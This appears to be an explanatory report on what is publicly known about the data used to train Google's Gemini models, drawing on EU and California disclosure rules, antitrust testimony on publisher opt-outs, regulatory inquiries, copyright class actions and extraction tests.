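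Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies, and Google did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Google had published its Gemini 3 Pro summary by then, so it may not have received a request in this round. A company that ignores a request risks a second one and then a fine. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but under the Commission's notice it may not check whether particular works were in the training data.

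California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released since January 2022 that the public can use. It is therefore broad enough to cover the first Gemini models, for which the EU deadline is still months away. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law aims to help consumers compare systems.

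*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), AGORA's copy of the law, lists 12 items that developers must disclose. It is unclear which document Google relies on to comply, but its EU summary would not be enough. California requires developers to disclose whether datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, when they collected the data and when they first used each dataset. Google's EU summary does not directly state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and it gives only a cut-off date for data collection, January 2025. The EU form requires more information than California does about crawlers, domains, opt-outs and illegal content.

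California's law is also weaker in practice. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and does not address trade secrets.

### Secrecy and its costs

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. The choice and mix of training data affect how good a model is, and a competitor could copy them if they were published. The Commission accepted this argument, so developers can keep the mix secret and disclose little about licensed data. It reasoned that the rights holders in a licensing deal already know about the deal.

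Google's answers to Stanford relied more on security, arguing that detailed disclosure would help attackers "poison" the data, for example by planting harmful text on a website the company is likely to crawl. This is a serious concern for small or obscure sources, where an attacker could use an exact list to find which pages to alter. The argument is less convincing for the largest websites, which anyone would expect a web-scale dataset to include.

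Critics think the form already concedes too much. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that the AI Office had replaced its proposal for precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Many had not specified which version of Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of the web, they had used.

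A small newspaper that wants to know whether its articles trained Gemini would get little help from Google's summary. Its server logs may show visits from Google's crawlers, but those crawlers also build the search index, and Google did not mention AI training in describing their purposes. Google-Extended would let the newspaper refuse future use but would not show whether Google had already used its articles. The newspaper could write to Google, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer such questions. The lack of evidence can matter in court. In a case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that a publisher's articles had trained Gemini.

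Secrecy about sources also makes it harder to assess the internal review that Google DeepMind described in 2023. The EU form has no field for ingestion requests, reviewers, refusals or access controls, so even a complete summary could not show that a review took place. A detailed summary might still have provided indirect evidence. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that a developer needs accurate, current records of its datasets to complete the form well, and the 2023 data team was supposed to keep a catalogue of such records. Google may have this catalogue, but its staff could have written "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" without consulting it.

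## What courts, regulators and extraction tests show about the data used

Court cases and official investigations have produced the most specific evidence so far about Google's training data, although much of it remains sealed. Google decided what to write in its model cards and EU summary, but in these proceedings outsiders can question its staff under oath and demand internal documents. None of the proceedings concerns data about weapons or other dangerous subjects.

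| Proceeding | Period and part of Google | 2023 claim it tests | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US search antitrust case | Gemini data, 2024–2025; Google DeepMind and Search | Sources, filtering, records | Sworn testimony and court findings |
| French competition fine | Bard, 2023; Google | Sources | Finding that Google did not contest |
| Irish data protection inquiry | PaLM 2, a 2023 model; Google Ireland | Review before use | Open question |
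| European Commission inquiry | Web and YouTube content, opened December 2025; Google | Sources | Suspicion |
| UK competition measures | AI training and search features, 2026; Google | Filtering at publishers' request | Rules, not evidence of past conduct |
| US class action over books and images | Models released from 2021, including Gemini; Google | Sources, review, records | Allegations that cite sealed documents |

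### Half of one dataset

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. At a hearing on remedies in May 2025, a government lawyer questioned Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, about an internal document dated 26 August 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, the document showed that Google had started with 160 billion tokens and removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out of AI training. Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed 50% of the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

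This is the best public evidence that Google DeepMind filters data before using it, as it claimed in 2023. The figure comes from an internal document, and a senior employee confirmed it under oath. It also shows a kind of filtering that the 2023 paragraph did not mention.

The 160 billion tokens almost certainly describe one dataset among many, since they would be only 8% of the data for Llama 2, a model from 2023. Google therefore did not necessarily discard half of Gemini's training data. The dataset may have contained an unusually large amount of professional publishing, because publishers have the most reason to opt out. The document refers to "Gemini v3", which may or may not be the Gemini 3 that Google released 15 months later.

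Other evidence from the case supports the 2023 claims about sources and records. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google pre-trains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, a dataset built from a repository of public web documents that Google's search crawler has visited in the last few months. The public version of the ruling redacts the repository's size, but an internal document describes Common Crawl, whose latest release has just over 3 billion documents, as much smaller. The "publicly available sources" of 2023 therefore include material that Google's own search engine gathered.

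The US Department of Justice's proposed findings (2025) also cite a pre-training data card for "Gemini v3" that lists extensive datasets. The cited passage is 55 pages long, whereas the whole public card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six. Google evidently keeps much fuller records than it publishes. The list is the kind of catalogue that the 2023 data team was supposed to keep, though it does not show that anyone reviewed the datasets.

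### Where the opt-out ends

The same testimony showed that the Google-Extended opt-out restricts what Google DeepMind can train on, but not what Google's search division can. Asked whether the search division could take a Gemini model and train it on content that publishers had withheld, Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search."

If a newspaper opts out through Google-Extended, Google DeepMind leaves the newspaper's articles out when it trains the base Gemini model. Google's search division can then train that model further on data that includes those articles. Google uses customised Gemini models of this kind for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

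Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google-Extended, Google's opt-out for publishers, covers training foundation models. It also covers grounding, in which a model looks up information before answering, for the Gemini app and for Vertex AI, a cloud service. It does not cover fine-tuning search models or displaying content in AI Overviews. A publisher could avoid both by blocking Google's search crawler, but Mehta called that "not a tenable choice" because the publisher could disappear from search results.

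The 2023 paragraph describes how Google DeepMind's teams obtain data, so none of this contradicts it, but the paragraph guarantees little about Google's products. After a dataset passes every control at Google DeepMind, another division can add back the material those controls removed. The search division may have its own review, but Google DeepMind's policy would not describe it.

Google blurred this distinction in its public statements. Two weeks before Collins testified, Google said in the G7 process that it acquires content responsibly, "such as by giving websites the ability to opt out" of AI training, without mentioning the exception for search. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, Google first described Google-Extended accurately, as a control over whether sites help improve Gemini and Vertex AI, but then wrote that any publisher could use it "to opt out of model training", which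 is too broad.

Some staff had been aware of the problem for at least a year. The US Department of Justice quoted an internal document about an April 2024 decision on how much control to give publishers. Google chose to keep its existing arrangement and "silently update" its documentation. In the document, staff advised against telling publishers that they were opting out of training, to avoid explaining the difference between training Gemini and training Search's AI. The government saw this as deliberate ambiguity. That is a litigant's interpretation, but the quotations make it hard to attribute Google's later wording to ignorance.

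The government asked Mehta to make Google offer a separate opt-out for each product. He refused, partly because no publisher had testified and partly because the illegal conduct involved Google's contracts with companies that distribute its search engine. He did not rule that Google's treatment of publishers was lawful.

Penske Media, a publisher, has raised that question again in a lawsuit. It argues that publishers can get search traffic from Google only if they let Google use their articles for AI. At a hearing in August 2026, Mehta said this "all seems really unfair", according to *Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem* (Kint, 2026). Kint runs a trade group for publishers and openly supports Penske. Google's lawyers replied that AI Overviews are a product improvement and that the predicted harm to publishers is "way too speculative". Mehta's remarks are not a ruling,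 and he may still decide for Google.

The antitrust case also clarified what "proprietary data" might include. Bloomberg reported that the August 2024 document listed YouTube videos and records of people's search sessions as data that could improve Google's models. In a comment on another document, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wondered how much a model would gain from training on search data, including rankings. Collins was not aware that Google had built such a model.

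The US Department of Justice cited a Google witness who said that the company trains search-specific Gemini models on people's queries and automatically removes personally identifiable information before using query data. If so, Google applies a privacy control to data outside Google DeepMind, but that does not show how well the control works.

### News articles, personal data and YouTube

In March 2024, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about its dealings with news publishers. Only part of the case concerned AI. Reuters' *Google hit with 250 million euro fine* (2024) reports that Google trained Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on content from publishers and news agencies without notifying them. The authority's *Related rights* adds that Google had offered no way to keep content out of Bard without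 affecting how it appeared on other Google services.

Google agreed not to contest the facts and said it settled "because it is time to move on". This is not a full admission, but it leaves little doubt that the "publicly available sources" included news articles. On AI, the authority objected that Google had not informed publishers or given them a separate way to refuse, which made it harder for them to negotiate payment. That objection is separate from whether Google needed a licence to train on the articles.

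The case is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind's review. Google introduced Bard in early 2023, before it formed Google DeepMind, so the review that Google DeepMind described in October 2023 may not have covered Bard's data. If it did, the lawyers involved should have noticed the commitments Google made to French publishers in June 2022. Google-Extended later gave publishers the separate choice they had lacked with Bard, but AI Overviews then created much the same problem in search.

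An Irish inquiry comes closest to addressing whether Google reviewed its data before using it. In September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) began investigating PaLM 2, the language model that preceded Gemini. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before some uses of personal data. The regulator is examining whether Google had to produce one before it processed Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2 and, if so, whether it did.

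The regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome. A finding against Google would show that the company had not done a legally required check, which would cast doubt on how thorough its internal review was at the time. Staff could still have checked a dataset's origins and licence without writing the assessment the law requires, so the finding would not prove that there was no review.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of material from web publishers and YouTube for AI (Fortune, 2025). Much of the dispute concerns YouTube's terms. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* explains that people who upload videos must let Google use their data for several purposes, including training generative AI, without payment. YouTube's policies also bar rival developers from training on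 the videos. The Commission stressed that opening the investigation did not prejudge its result.

A dataset of YouTube videos could pass the 2023 review and still be contentious. A reviewer who checked a video's origin and licence would find that the uploader had accepted terms allowing AI training, but this would not resolve the Commission's concern about whether a dominant company may demand such terms. The terms give Google permission, and the August 2024 document shows that it considered YouTube as a source, but neither identifies any video in Gemini's training data.

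British regulators have concentrated on giving publishers more control. Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out* lists measures including opt-outs for individual pages as well as whole sites, and a ban on demoting sites that opt out. Google would also have to publish clear information about how it uses publishers' content in AI training and explain the limits of Google-Extended. This would address the ambiguity in its statements to the G7 and to Parliament.

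Another measure would stop Google from getting around an opt-out by obtaining publishers' content through other companies' scrapers. Google-Extended works through a file on the publisher's own website, so it does not automatically cover copies of an article elsewhere. In 2023, Google DeepMind named curated public datasets as one of its data sources, and these could contain such copies. It is unclear whether Google removes an opted-out publisher's articles from datasets that others collected.

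Roxanne Carter, a Google public policy manager, told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that the company should not have to pay to train on freely available content. She also said that publishers could opt out of training without suffering in search, but did not comment when asked whether the same was true of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *Google IP boss*).

Google later announced a setting that lets publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. Critics quoted in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* objected that the setting controls where content appears but does not guarantee that Google will stop training on it. Google pointed to Google-Extended, which has the gap that Collins described.

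### Books, images and the sealed approvals

A proposed class action in California, brought by authors and artists, is the lawsuit most likely to reveal how Google reviewed its datasets. It began in July 2023, before Google DeepMind published its policy. The plaintiffs accuse Google of copying books and images without permission to train models including PaLM 2, Gemini and the image generator Imagen.

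The plaintiffs initially struggled to show which models had used their work. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims about 10 models because the plaintiffs had not connected those models to their works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Gemini was not one of the 10, and part of the case went ahead.

Google has since let the plaintiffs' experts inspect samples of its training data. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Weaver, Saveri and colleagues (2025), asked the court to let their clients represent other copyright owners. One proposed group is owners whose books came from the web addresses of "shadow libraries", sites that distribute pirated books. The public version of the motion blacks out most of what the experts found, so readers can see little of the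 evidence for the accusation.

The same motion contains some of the best evidence that Google had an approval process. It cites a series of internal exhibits as "data cards and data approvals for models". Documents of this kind very probably exist, because opposing lawyers had no reason to invent a label that makes Google look careful. They may be the records that Google DeepMind described in 2023, but the public version of the motion does not show who wrote them, what they approved or whether anyone ever refused a dataset.

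The lawyers also say that Google handles data systematically, putting every item through the same steps. This fits the 2023 account of a single procedure, but their claim deserves less weight. A class action needs issues that the court can decide for everyone at once, so the lawyers benefit from presenting Google's conduct as uniform.

If the experts did find pirated books, the approvals could show whether reviewers knowingly allowed a shadow library, which would reflect badly on their judgement, or approved a huge web crawl without noticing that it included pages from pirate sites, which would suggest their checks weren't thorough enough.

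Book publishers have made similar accusations. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, Cengage and Hachette alleged that Google downloaded pirated books and extracted others from behind paywalls. They tried to join the California case, then withdrew and sued elsewhere.

In a class action reported in July 2026, publishers allege that Google trained Gemini on works they had supplied for Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). No court had ruled on the claim at the time. If the claim is correct, the books came from a legitimate source, and a reviewer would have had to notice that permission to display or sell a book may not include permission to train on it. The case tests Google DeepMind's 2023 description of its review, which made no promises, more closely than a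 pirated copy would, because the company wrote that reviewers check the licence as well as the origin.

Google disputes the claims in the California case. At a hearing in February 2026, it argued that it had acquired the books and images legitimately, according to Miller's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (2026). Courthouse News' *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) reports that Google also argued that it does not need individual permission to use content uploaded to its services.

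The plaintiffs also expect Google to rely on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market. If the defence succeeded, Google's reviewers could lawfully have approved unlicensed books. That outcome would also be consistent with the 2023 paragraph, because Google DeepMind never claimed to have a licence for all its training data.

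The plaintiffs concede that Google has some licences. Their proposed classes exclude works covered by agreements that expressly allow Google to use them for AI. This concession supports the 2023 claim that Google licenses data from third parties, especially because the plaintiffs have a strong incentive to dispute it.

More evidence may take a while to appear. Lee paused the exchange of evidence in February while she considered whether to certify the classes. In October, both sides were still opposing an attempt by seven textbook authors to join the case and lead their own group, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026).

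### What memorised text can prove

People without access to Google's datasets can try an extraction test. A researcher gives a model the opening of a known text, asks it to continue and measures how much of the answer matches the original word for word. A match of several hundred words is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, because it would almost never happen by chance. The researcher must turn off web search first, since a model that can look up the text may copy it.

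Even a perfect match does not show where the developer got the text. If Gemini reproduced a chapter of a novel, Google might have licensed the book, scanned a library copy, or collected the chapter from a pirate site. The output would be the same in each case because the copies contain the same words. To identify the source, a researcher would need the lineage records or the web addresses stored with the data. The output also would not show whether a reviewer had approved the dataset.

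A failed extraction test proves even less about what a model was trained on. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that language models can lose information from their training data and are less reliable on little-known information than on material that appears often in it. Extraction therefore works best for famous books, which appear on many websites, and worst for obscure ones. An author whose novel sold 500 copies might get no match from Gemini even if Google had trained it on the whole book.
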